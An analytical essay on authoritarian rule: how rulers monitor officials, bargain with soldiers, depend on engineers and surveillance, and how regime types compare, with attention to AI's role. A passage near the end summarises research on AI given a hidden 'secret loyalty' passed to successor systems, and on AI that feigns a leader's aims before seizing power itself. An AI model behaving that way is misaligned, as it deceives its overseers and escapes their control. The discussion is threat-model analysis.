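Much of what a ruler knows about his officials comes from records they write themselves. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from villages based on those reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Egorov and Sonin suggest that the preference for loyalty over competence was partly responsible. Software with only the officials' figures to work from would have relied on the same false reports, although it might have flagged some of the figures as implausible.

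AI makes such lies harder to sustain when it can compare official reports with information from other sources. It can check a reported harvest against satellite images, or a declared salary against bank transfers. An official who falsifies one record may now have to falsify several, including some kept by offices where he has no allies.

But once officials know what the system measures, they can change their behaviour to suit it. A district chief can put a new flat in a cousin's name, or hold a sensitive meeting at a wedding instead of in his office. An official judged on how quickly he closes cases can close them without solving anything. An official who wants to obstruct an order can follow every procedure so carefully that the order is never carried out, and software that checks whether he followed the rules will rate him highly.

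The ablest officials will probably be the best at this, which brings back the loyalty-competence trade-off. If the able adviser in the example learns to hide his dealings so well that the software has only a 10% chance of exposing him, the bribe he needs falls from 26 to 10, close to the 8 he would want without monitoring. The software might still catch his less able colleagues, but they were less dangerous to begin with.

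Lian warns that the police can refuse to make an arrest even when the system identifies the right person. The official who reads the alerts can also warn a friend or report an enemy. Monitoring everyone who handles the alerts would produce more alerts for someone else to handle.

A ruler who trusted his monitoring would have less reason to pass over able people, so the best sign that monitoring works would be a change in whom he appoints. Researchers could repeat Mattingly's comparison in countries that watch their officers closely, and see whether domestic threats still push rulers to appoint loyal officers with less experience. If so, the rulers probably don't believe that software has made able officers safe to appoint.

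### Replacing officials in the Emirates and Russia

Replacing officials with AI avoids many of these problems, because a ruler doesn't have to monitor an official he no longer employs. In the example where one threat in five is serious, a ruler advised by a machine that is as skilled as the able adviser and doesn't take bribes would mobilise in 36% of cases, compared with 84% under the dull adviser. The machine would also remove the risk that the adviser betrays him, so he would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence, though he would depend on the engineers who maintain it.

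The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious programme, a plan to move half of government work to AI agents within two years of April 2026. In late November the cabinet approved a strategy for doing this, along with FedAI, a shared platform that gives government bodies access to AI models and tools. Two days later the government named the first 17 companies and organisations that would supply it (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*).

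The strategy's targets include cutting the time government operations take by at least half, improving the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%, and running at least 90% of the agents and models on secure government infrastructure. Another target is to train 80,000 federal employees in AI, and Ata reports in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* that nine firms will help with the training. A government that planned to dismiss most of its staff soon would have little reason to train so many of them. Agents could handle half of all government processes while most employees kept their jobs and supervised the agents.

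As of late 2026, the government is still far from its target of half, but it has built much of the organisation it needs to add more agents. The four agents launched in May do routine work such as tax audits. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that opened the programme's work on strategy, which one official described as its operational start. In October Dubai began a separate programme that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Mira, an AI assistant for government services, is due in March 2027.

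Russia has made a similar forecast, but without committing to replace any officials by a particular date. According to Gunitsky, the minister for digital development said at a forum in Moscow in 2025 that AI could replace half of all Russian officials, or perhaps a few more.

Russian agencies already use AI. Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, has said that biometric software lets its investigators search terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes this as one of several ways dictatorships use AI to strengthen their rule. But it may also make the Kremlin more dependent on the committee, because the software helps investigators do more without replacing them.

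The trade-off between loyalty and competence is also less severe in the jobs that the first Emirati agents do than in security posts. A ruler could always safely hire a talented tax auditor, because an auditor who turns on him can do little harm. Automating the audits may make the government more efficient, but the ruler must still choose between an able security chief and a loyal one.

The programme's later stages may come closer to that choice. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026) lists strategy, foresight, policy and government performance among the areas that the August workshop covered. Senior advisers work on these subjects, and a ruler could use an agent to check their advice long before he trusted it enough to replace them. An adviser who exaggerated a threat, or kept quiet about one, could then be contradicted by a machine that the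 challengers couldn't bribe. Huda Al Hashimi, the official who spoke for the programme, described the intended relationship as "Human leads, AI enables", which leaves the senior advisers in their posts for now.

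## Soldiers, police and engineers: the leverage of those who protect the ruler

A crowd can bring down a ruler even if all his allies are loyal. On most days the police and the secret service can handle this control problem by arresting or frightening a few people at a time, before opponents organise. But these forces usually lack the numbers, equipment and training to stop tens of thousands of people in the streets. Soldiers can, and if they know the ruler has nobody else to turn to, they can ask for a great deal in return.

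Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, argues that this dependence creates a moral hazard, meaning that people the ruler can't fully control can profit at his expense. The weapons, money and legal immunity that help soldiers suppress an uprising also help them threaten the ruler. David Hume made a similar observation in 1741, writing that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals but had to win over the soldiers he used to do it.

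### What soldiers can demand

A ruler can keep soldiers out of politics where mass protest is rare, or where he fears it less than he fears a strong army. Tunisia's first two presidents, Habib Bourguiba and Ben Ali, left everyday repression to the police and barred soldiers even from the ruling party. When members of the military tried to take part in the party's 1979 congress, Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed the defence minister. The presidents called in the army a few times, including during a national strike in 1978 and bread riots in 1984, but the soldiers went straight back to their barracks afterwards. This arrangement lasted until the uprising that began in 2010 overwhelmed the police. The army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused to help the police, and Ben Ali fled the country.

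By contrast, the Cuban governments that followed the fall of the dictator Gerardo Machado in 1933 could not keep order without the army. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the size of the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez. Congress removed him because it expected a coup if it refused, and the next president did as the army wished. Svolik calls this military tutelage. A list of coups might leave out Gómez's removal because the army did not have to stage one.

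Between these extremes, soldiers are strong enough to make demands, but the ruler doesn't need them enough to grant every one. He defies some of their demands to find out how serious they are, and they threaten to intervene. Both sides would rather avoid a coup, but either may push too far. Svolik calls this brinkmanship bargaining and gives an example from Pakistan, although its government was elected. In 1998 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, still popular after a landslide victory, forced out an army chief who had proposed giving the military a permanent say in security policy. A year later, when he was less popular, he tried to dismiss the next army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army deposed him.

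In an invented example, the population poses a threat of size t, and the ruler arms his soldiers in proportion to it. If they intervene, they can take benefits worth t from him. The split also encourages the opposition, which costs him another t. Intervening has a cost for the soldiers as well, but only they know what it is. As far as the ruler can tell, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. He offers them privileges worth x, and they intervene if t minus their cost is more than x. His expected loss is then

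x + [(t − x)/40] × (2t − x),

and he chooses the offer that makes this as small as possible.

| Mass threat (t) | Privileges the ruler offers (x) | Chance that the soldiers intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 0 | 20% |
| 16 | 4 | 30% |
| 24 | 16 | 20% |
| 32 | 28 | 10% |
| 40 | 40 | 0% |

When the threat is 8, the soldiers are too weak to be worth buying off, so the ruler takes a small risk and pays them nothing. When it is 40, a quarrel is too dangerous, so he gives them everything they could have taken. Intervention is most likely in between, where he offers less than the soldiers might want and hopes they won't act. If he knew exactly how much they would lose by intervening, he could always offer just enough to prevent a coup.

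In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) derives the same rise and fall from a formal model and finds support for it in a large original dataset on military interventions. Researchers cannot directly measure how large an uprising a ruler has to fear, so any such test depends on the proxy they choose.

### Which side the army takes

An army's position under a dictatorship also affects what it does in an uprising. Tunisia's soldiers had few privileges to defend, so they lost little when Ben Ali fell. Egypt's army had been the regime's main support since officers overthrew the monarchy in 1952, and it owned businesses. It could have defended Mubarak to keep its privileges, but it would have risked losing everything if the uprising had succeeded. It sided with the protesters, then proposed constitutional principles that would have left all military affairs, including the army's budget, to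 its own council.

In January 2012, Svolik predicted that Egypt's future elected leaders would be tempted to use their popularity to challenge the army. President Mohamed Morsi retired the country's top generals that August, and the army removed him the following July. Egypt is only one case, but Svolik made the prediction before either event.

Rulers can make it harder for soldiers to change sides by recruiting them from a group that would suffer if the regime fell. The Asads in Syria favoured Alawis, members of a minority Shia sect, for senior security posts. Alawi officers had reason to fear that an uprising would turn on all Alawis, so they fought for the regime. Qaddafi gave the most sensitive posts in Libya to his relatives and members of his tribe. Foreign troops can also protect a ruler. Saudi Arabia sent 1,200 troops to Bahrain in 2011, when protests almost brought down the monarchy.

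### Forces that watch each other

The guardianship dilemma applies even where the population is quiet, because any force strong enough to protect the ruler is strong enough to remove him. A ruler can reduce this risk by dividing the force. Suppose a plotter needs the consent of the commander of the capital's troops and has a 50% chance of getting it. If the ruler splits the troops among three commanders who report to him separately, and the plotter needs all three, the chance falls to 12.5% if they decide independently. But the ruler may also need all three in an uprising, and if each is 90% likely to fight, the chance that all of them do is only 73%.

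Rulers divide their secret police for the same reason. In her 2016 book *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, Sheena Greitens found that rulers who mainly fear a coup tend to set up several competing agencies and staff them from a narrow social group. Competing agencies keep information from one another, and officers from a narrow group have few contacts outside it. As a result, the agencies often can't tell who is organising the opposition, and they hurt many people who aren't. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek brought his rival security services together in the 1950s, and violence fell as surveillance became more thorough. In the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, the security forces became more divided and violence rose.

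This evidence comes from detailed histories of a few countries, and rulers choose how to organise their police partly in response to dangers that could themselves cause violence. But Greitens's account explains why protection against a coup can leave a ruler less safe from the population. Indiscriminate violence gives people who had stayed out of politics a reason to join the opposition.

Security agencies can fail a ruler without plotting against him. *Preventive Repression* (2018), by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, models security agents who can profit from their jobs through political influence, which takes benefits from the ruler, or through corruption. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive if his agents can only seek influence than if they can also be corrupt. This is probably because officers lose their influence when the ruler falls but can keep their bribes.

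AI could reduce the disadvantages of dividing security agencies. Software could combine the files of three rival services without any contact between their officers. The ruler would then get as much information as a single service would provide, without giving any one commander control of it. But whoever ran the combined system would have access to everything the three services knew.

### Replacing soldiers with machines

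Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a much larger claim in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a dictator's need for soldiers, civil servants and workers spreads power through society, and that sufficiently advanced AI could end that need by letting him replace people with machines that obey only him. Autonomous weapons and robots could replace soldiers, and other machines could do the work of strikers. Once in power, he could even replace the allies who helped him get there.

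The claim is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development, and about robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that such capabilities were far beyond the AI of 2025, but that many researchers thought them plausible within five or ten years. Armies would also have to adopt the machines, and no army has yet replaced its soldiers with them. The argument is therefore about where the technology could lead, and has little bearing on how secure today's rulers are.

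Such machines would still take orders from somebody. A general planning a coup today has to persuade other officers and count on ordinary soldiers to obey. If he commanded a robot force that followed his orders alone, he would not need those officers or soldiers. Forethought lists military officials, heads of state and the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. The guardianship dilemma would disappear only if the ruler could command the machines himself and be sure that nobody else could.

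Getting to that point could also be dangerous. In the row of the table where the mass threat is 32, the ruler gives the soldiers privileges worth 28, and they have a 10% chance of intervening. If machines then protected him from the population but the soldiers kept their weapons, a quarrel with the army would no longer help the opposition. He would have less reason to keep the soldiers happy, so his optimal offer would fall to 12 and the chance of intervention would rise to 50%. That chance would fall to zero only if the machines could also stop the soldiers from taking anything from him.

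Lian's warning that the police can refuse to make an arrest is about surveillance. A ruler whose software recognises a protester's face still depends on the police to arrest the protester. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mostly concerned with machines that could do the enforcing, such as a robot that makes the arrest without the police, so both arguments can be right.

Some enforcement already needs fewer police officers. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by switching their Covid health codes to red. A red code could keep people out of public places or confine them to their homes. The officials didn't have to send police after each depositor, although a red code has little effect if nobody enforces it at the station gate. A ruler can also freeze bank accounts or cancel travel permits remotely.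 These measures work best on people who have something to lose and are acting largely alone, and are much less useful against a crowd that has already gathered.

### Ten threats among a million people

AI might still protect a ruler if it could find the organisers before the crowd formed. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that this is extremely difficult because real opponents are so rare. They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably miss at most one of the ten. But it will also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat.

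Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more processing power can't change this arithmetic. The formula stays the same, but its result depends heavily on the error rate, which better AI might reduce. The table uses the same error rate for threats and for innocent people.

| Accuracy | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 1% |
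| 99.99% | about 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | about 10 | 50% |

A second check would also help. If investigators used different evidence to re-examine everyone the system had flagged, and were also right 99% of the time, about 100 innocent people would remain on the list. More would remain if both checks relied on the same phone records and so made the same mistakes.

A police state might also cope with 10,000 false alarms more easily than the argument suggests. If each name took one day to investigate, 45 investigators could clear the list in about a year. AI agents could probably do much of that work faster. Joshi and Feldstein (2026) note in their introduction, *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, that AI already lets security officers go through messages, bank records and location data much faster than by hand, and that falling costs are making such tools affordable for poorer governments. But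 a ruler who arrests everyone on the list instead of investigating them gives 10,000 families a grievance. In a country of 90 million, the same error rate would produce 900,000 false alarms.

The arithmetic matters less when the police already know whom they are looking for. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* accepts that AI can identify known people in controlled settings, and Russia has used it this way. According to The Signal (2023), facial recognition helped the authorities arrest hundreds of people. At first they looked for people who had already taken part in protests. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they also intercepted protesters before they could demonstrate.

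Even if AI became more accurate, citizens would adapt to it, as monitored officials do. If citizens leave their phones at home or use coded language, the signs that identified last year's organisers no longer work. Repression can also spoil the data the software learns from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes research on China which found that AI became less accurate at censorship where there was already more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and collecting more data did not easily solve the problem. If the finding holds for today's much stronger models, AI will be least reliable in a crisis, when a ruler most needs a warning.

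### Cameras and gunfire in Iran

After the protests that began in 2022 under the slogan "Women, Life, Freedom", Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to break it. In January 2026, millions of people took to the streets across all 31 provinces in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The regime stayed in power by firing on the protesters and using foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian estimate that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, but they give no source.

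The uprising shows that a government with AI cameras can still face mass protest and need armed men to survive it. The cameras may still have had an effect. The government had installed them to enforce a dress code, and nobody knows how many people would have protested without them. The forces that did the shooting mattered most to the regime's survival. Ben Ali lost power in a similar situation because his army refused to help him. Foreign fighters may be useful against protesters because they have no relatives in the crowd.

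*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by Martin Beraja and colleagues, examined facial recognition and unrest across China from the early 2010s. It found that local unrest led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is evidence that surveillance can help a regime deal with protest, although the study covers an earlier generation of AI.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have nevertheless continued to rise. The two findings are compatible, because surveillance can prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause others. Carrozza and colleagues also stress that the Chinese system still employs many people, including neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police.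 China built this network before it added AI. A government that buys the cameras without such a network can watch people cheaply, but may have few loyal agents to act on what it sees.

### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue in *The AI Autocrat* that once AI systems work, the ruler depends on the engineers. The people who maintain a surveillance system can influence which threats it flags and which reports reach the ruler, who might never notice.

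In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, sent his men towards Moscow, and Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky imagines a future mutiny in which the warnings come through software. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could help without firing a shot, by delaying the alerts a few hours or letting a recognition system fail. They would resemble the vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, who can betray the ruler by keeping quiet about a serious threat.

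Gunitsky's evidence that regimes know about this dependence comes from Russia. When IT specialists began to leave the country after February 2022, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, IT workers received full waivers. A regime may need only a few engineers to run an AI system, but it has to keep the whole profession content because it can't know in advance which ones it will need and can't train replacements quickly.

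These concessions show that programmers were scarce and could leave, but they are weaker evidence that programmers had power over Putin. Russia needed IT workers for its banks, its weapons industry and the replacement of foreign software, and any government at war might have tried to keep them. A profession that can emigrate can bargain for better terms without being able to choose the next president. The Praetorian Guard could kill an emperor and install another, whereas engineers who cut off a ruler's information would still need someone with soldiers to take advantage of it.

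Engineers may also find it hard to act together, because a regime can split a system among several teams and have each check the others' work, as rulers have long done with their guards. This would make secret sabotage riskier, but the ruler would need more engineers, and more people would see how the system works. If the teams stopped sharing information, he would also have the problem Greitens found in divided secret police.

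Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so they also depend on foreign companies. Gunitsky's example is the giant data centre that the Emirates are building with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate it under American law. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A ruler whose police relied on those models would have lost access to them without having done anything to provoke it.

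Rulers have used foreign guards for centuries because foreigners have no local following and so are unlikely to take the throne. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid the company of American security contractor Erik Prince half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. A foreign AI company is even less likely to seize power, but it also has to obey its own government, whereas a mercenary battalion mainly answers to whoever pays it. Relying on such a company therefore reduces the risk of a coup but adds the risk that another country will switch off the ruler's protection.

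He could avoid the switch by downloading an open model, one whose developer lets anyone run it on their own computers. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish such models. No supplier can withdraw a copy he already has. But he would still need chips to run it and engineers to adapt and maintain it, so he would depend less on foreigners and more on his own technical staff. He would also have to trust the developer not to have hidden anything in the model, which is difficult to check.

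### If AI could maintain itself

The argument about engineers depends on AI systems needing people to maintain them. Gunitsky accepts that this may change, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, by contrast, argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that even AI with human-level general intelligence would not make a bureaucracy without people possible.

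AI that could repair and retrain itself would weaken the engineers' bargaining position. The Kremlin had to favour a whole profession because it didn't know which members it would need. A regime whose AI did most of its own engineering might need only a handful of people, and could pay each of them well or watch them closely. But each of them could do more damage, and fewer colleagues would be able to notice it.

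The people who set up the system would also keep some influence after they left. Forethought warns that developers could give AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve one person while working for another. The AI could then pass this loyalty on to a successor it helped build. A ruler could dismiss all his engineers and still have AI guards loyal to one of them. He would have to test the system to find out, and he might need another AI to do the testing.

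Even honest engineers might fail to make the AI loyal to anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a leader who seizes power with AI that only pretends to share his aims. They write that the takeover might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

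## Personalist, military and party rule, and how the types compare with coalition size

Selectorate theory is about the number of supporters a ruler has, and power-sharing models are about how much power those supporters have. Barbara Geddes looks instead at the organisation they belong to. An army officer, a party official and a dictator's cousin may all help run a dictatorship, but they have different things to lose when it ends, so they behave differently when it is in trouble.

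Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, used this idea to explain why scholars disagreed about how dictatorships end. Studies of Latin America attributed their end to quarrels within the government, while studies of Africa found that rulers held on until protest forced them to give way. Geddes argued that these studies covered different kinds of regime. Military rule was more common in Latin America, and quarrels among leaders are far more dangerous to military regimes than to party or personalist ones.

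### What officers, party officials and cronies have to lose

According to the research that Geddes reviews, most professional soldiers care more about the survival and effectiveness of the army than about holding office. They want discipline, a decent budget and freedom from civilian interference. The worst outcome for them is a civil war between parts of the army, so an officer who hears of a coup plot mainly wants to know how many others will join.

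Geddes represents this with a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple disagree about whether to see a film or an opera but would rather go together than alone. In her version, which uses illustrative payoffs, most officers would rather stay in the barracks and a minority would rather seize power.

| What the officers do | Payoff to the majority | Payoff to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| All stay in the barracks | 5 | 4 |
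| All seize power | 4 | 5 |
| Only the minority tries, and fails | 3 | −20 |
| Only the majority seizes power | 0 | −10 |

Both groups do best when they act together, whether in power or out of it. If they had to choose at the same time, the minority should move only if it thought the chance of the majority joining was above about 62%. The majority should join only if it were more than 83% sure that the minority was going ahead. Plotters can avoid this uncertainty by acting first. Once they hold the presidential palace, the airport and the broadcasting stations, the other officers know what has happened, and most will go along to avoid a split.

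A group of Spanish officers tried this in 1981 by seizing the parliament. Most of the army would probably have accepted the coup if King Juan Carlos had not phoned the senior commanders to say he would resist. Some officers then stayed out because they were loyal to the king, and others because they now expected their colleagues to stay out. One of the plotters reportedly said afterwards that next time they should cut the king's phone line.

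The same reasoning can lead an army to give up power. When a quarrel among generals threatens to divide the troops, most officers would rather hand over the government than fight each other. They can usually return to the barracks with their careers intact, and a new government that fears the army may raise their pay.

Unlike military officers, party officials who lose office have no barracks to return to. Geddes describes the rivalry between party factions as a stag hunt, in which the hunters catch the deer only if nobody leaves the circle. She gives the leader's faction a payoff of 10 and its rivals 8 when both hold office. If the leader excludes the rivals, his faction gets 9 and they get 3, because their party connections still have some value. If the party loses power, both get nothing. The leader therefore has a reason to include his rivals, and they have a reason to accept.

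With these numbers, each faction does better in office whatever the other one does, so the game is not quite a stag hunt, in which a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too. This makes Geddes's argument stronger, because party officials don't have to guess what their colleagues will do before deciding to hold on to power.

Members of a personal ruler's circle also want to stay in office, but they risk much more if they are excluded, including poverty, exile, prison or murder. The people closest to the ruler can gain by excluding others, because fewer people then share the proceeds. Most of the circle have no career or following of their own, so they stay with the ruler in almost any crisis and lose everything when he falls.

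Only four of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's data lasted long after the ruler's death or removal. She suggests that personal rulers eliminate anyone able and ambitious enough to succeed them, which is the loyalty-competence trade-off applied to heirs. António Salazar's successor in Portugal, Marcelo Caetano, was a cautious man whom Salazar had long overshadowed, and his government fell after six years. In Nicaragua and Haiti, the dictators left power to their sons.

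### How the regimes lasted and ended

Geddes tested her argument on 163 regimes that existed in 94 countries at some point between 1946 and 1998. She left out monarchies and regimes that lasted less than three years. The table gives her results for the pure types.

| | Military | Personalist | Single-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of regimes that had ended | 9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
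| Share still in power in 1998 | 11% | 16% | 50% |
| Share that fell in an average five-year period | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Change in income per person in the year before the fall | +0.4% | −0.5% | −4% |

Military regimes fell most often, and after the mildest economic trouble. Geddes explains that even moderately bad news can split the officers. A personal ruler can survive a poor economy as long as he can pay his soldiers and officials, and a party can survive a deep recession. But the last row covers only regimes that fell. To measure how well each type withstands a recession, we would also need to know how many regimes went through one and survived.

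The types also ended differently. Military regimes usually negotiated their departure. They had many coups, but most replaced one general with another and left the army in charge. Personalist regimes most often ended in a coup. Revolts, assassinations or invasions were important causes in more than half of cases. About 31% of transitions from military rule led to a stable democracy, compared with 16% of those from personalist rule. Part of this difference arose because the countries under military rule were richer, but some remained when Geddes controlled for income.

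In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) extended the data to 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010, including monarchies and short-lived dictatorships. They define a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group supplies leaders and who influences policy. An autocratic regime starts when someone takes power undemocratically, when an elected government restricts competition, or when the army bans a popular party or dictates important policies. It ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when a different group seizes power, or when insiders change the basic rules.

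If a dictator's colleague replaces him, the regime continues. If a junta dominated by one ethnic group overthrows a junta dominated by another, a new regime begins, even though both juntas consist of officers and may be the same size. Under selectorate theory, this would not count as a change, because W and S would stay the same.

Geddes and colleagues classify a regime by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. This may be a party, a royal family, the army or a narrower group around one person. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but his regime counts as personalist because he excluded most of the army from decisions. A rival dataset that counts every ruler who has ever been an officer as military records more than twice as many years of military rule. Juan Perón founded a party in Argentina, but his regime doesn't count as party-based because he made nearly all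 the decisions himself.

In these data, half of all regimes lasted 14 years or less. The median was only eight years for military and personalist regimes, partly because the new data include short-lived regimes that Geddes left out. About 13% of military regimes fell in an average year. Force ended more than 80% of personalist regimes and more than 60% of party regimes, while most military regimes ended without force.

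Personal rulers have good reason to fight on. After losing office, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37% of the leaders of party regimes. Democracy protects former dictators, but personal rulers least. When a democracy followed, 80% of party leaders avoided all three fates, compared with only 36% of personal rulers. Democracy is also less likely when rulers hold on until they are forced out. It followed fewer than one in five regimes that ended by force, compared with almost three-quarters of those that did not. Geddes and colleagues warn that these simple comparisons do not show why the types differ.

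The Arab Spring was a small test of the typology. Using the record since 1990, Geddes and colleagues put the chance of democracy at about two in three for Tunisia and Egypt, whose old regimes they grouped with party rule, and one in two for Libya and Yemen, where the old regimes were personalist. They expected violence to lower these odds. Tunisia was already a democracy when they made these estimates, but its president dismantled much of that democracy after 2021. Egypt's army removed the elected president after a year, and Libya and Yemen fell into civil war.

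If we count Tunisia as the only success, the outcome is weak evidence against the forecast. Even if the odds were right and the four cases were independent, there would be one success or none about 19% of the time. The two party regimes also came closer to democracy than the two personalist ones.

### When a junta becomes one man's regime

Officers who plan a coup know that one of them may end up ruling the others. Argentina's armed forces spent months negotiating how to share power before taking over in 1976. Plotters also look for a leader who follows rules and has little charisma. Chile's generals thought Augusto Pinochet was such a leader, but he took control of the junta. Brazil's officers chose Humberto Castello Branco for similar reasons, and he did not try to become a personal ruler.

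Geddes classified a regime that changed in this way by its later period, which was usually more stable. This could make military rule look more fragile than it is, because a junta has to survive for a while before one officer can take it over. Suppose 100 juntas seize power, and each has a 10% chance of falling every year, whoever is in charge. After five years 59 are left, and one general takes control in half of them. The regimes we would label personalist then last 15 years on average and the military ones about eight, even though both faced the same risk of falling each year.

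These figures are close to the 15 and 9 years that Geddes found. The example doesn't prove that the labels produced the real gap, but average lengths alone can't rule that out. The labels are less likely to explain the different endings, because a junta's age doesn't obviously determine whether its members negotiate or fight.

A measure that can change every year avoids this problem. Geddes, Wright and Frantz produced one for their later book, *How Dictatorships Work*, which added time-varying features to the *Autocratic Regime Data Set*. Their measure scores personalism from 0 to 1 for each year using eight indicators, including whether the ruler personally controls the security services, has created his own paramilitary force, promotes officers for loyalty and picks the party's leadership. It can therefore show a regime becoming more personalist while a party or an army stays in power.

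The score is most useful for regimes near the boundary between two types, because it shows how close they are to that boundary, which a label doesn't. Geddes and colleagues placed both Egypt and Tunisia before 2011 just on the party side of the line. The presidents of both countries had concentrated much of the decision-making in their own hands, but the ruling parties still had some influence through the bureaucracy and offered ambitious people a way to rise. Qaddafi had concentrated power further in Libya, so his regime fell on the personalist side.

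Personalism scores are also the closest measure of lambda in these data, lambda being the ruler's own share of power in the Boix-Svolik model. But the scores are based on what a ruler has done, such as purging officers. A ruler with the power to do this may not have needed to, so his score could understate his power.

Svolik's more basic objection is that the types mix separate dimensions, namely whether soldiers take part in government, whether a party organises it, and how far one person dominates it. A regime can be military, party-based and personalist at the same time. In Svolik's account, leaders can take power away from a party, an army or a royal family, so personal rule can develop under any of the other types. He prefers to record each feature separately.

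Geddes's own data partly support this objection. They include hybrids of every combination, including five regimes classed as all three types at once. Three of these five were still in power in 1998, a higher share than for any pure type. Five cases are too few to prove much, but the triple label doesn't show whether the party, the army or the ruler kept these regimes in power.

Supporters of the typology can reply that it still predicts how regimes end and what happens to their leaders. This is a good reason to use it for forecasting, but a category can predict an outcome without identifying its cause. If party regimes last longer because the party controls promotions, as Magaloni's model implies, then a party regime should become more fragile when its leader takes control of promotions, even if it is still classified as a party regime. Researchers can test this only if they measure personalism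 separately from party rule.

### Coalition size against eight other measures

Geddes designed her types to explain how regimes break down, whereas selectorate theory is mostly about what governments provide. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a measure of coalition size from V-Dem's expert ratings. They compared how well it and eight widely used indicators of regime type predicted 30 measures of government policy, covering both public and private goods. Coalition size was generally the better predictor across all countries, among democracies alone and among autocracies alone.

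They used two tests, and both start from a model's likelihood, L, which is the probability that the model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities that the model has to estimate. Lower scores are better. The 2k is a penalty for complexity, because a model with more quantities to adjust can fit past data better even if it is no closer to the truth.

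In an invented example, a model based on coalition size estimates five quantities and has a log-likelihood of −1,000. A model based on regime types estimates eight and has a log-likelihood of −998. The regime-type model fits slightly better, but the coalition-size model has the lower, and therefore better, AIC (2,010 compared with 2,012).

A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the Vuong test is a way to check. For every observation, such as one country in one year, it takes the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. If m is the average difference, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of observations, the result is

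V = m√n / s.

In the simplest version of the test, one model fits significantly better if V is above about 2 or below about −2. With 400 observations, an average advantage of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, V is 2, which is just enough. If the standard deviation were 1, V would be 1, and neither model would fit significantly better.

If coalition size does well on these tests, it tracks differences in policy more closely than the other indicators do. That doesn't show that a larger coalition causes better policy. V-Dem's experts rated the institutions used to measure coalition size, so the measure would have an unfair advantage on any policy outcome that the same experts rated.

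The comparison also favoured selectorate theory by testing the kinds of outcomes it was designed to explain. These did not include coups or regime breakdown, so the result does not show that coalition size would predict those better. Geddes's theory gives little reason to expect all military regimes to adopt similar policies, because officers' backgrounds and ideologies differ between countries. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) point out that some military rulers have redistributed wealth, while others have protected the status quo. Knowing that officers are in charge may therefore help to predict how a regime will end, but not its policies, such as how many schools it will build.

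An earlier dispute shows how much such comparisons depend on statistical choices. The founding book of selectorate theory tried to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy, although the two usually go together. Its statistical tests controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S did not account for, so they attributed any effect that coalition size shared with democracy to coalition size alone. Clarke and Stone proved that this was equivalent to leaving democracy out of the tests.

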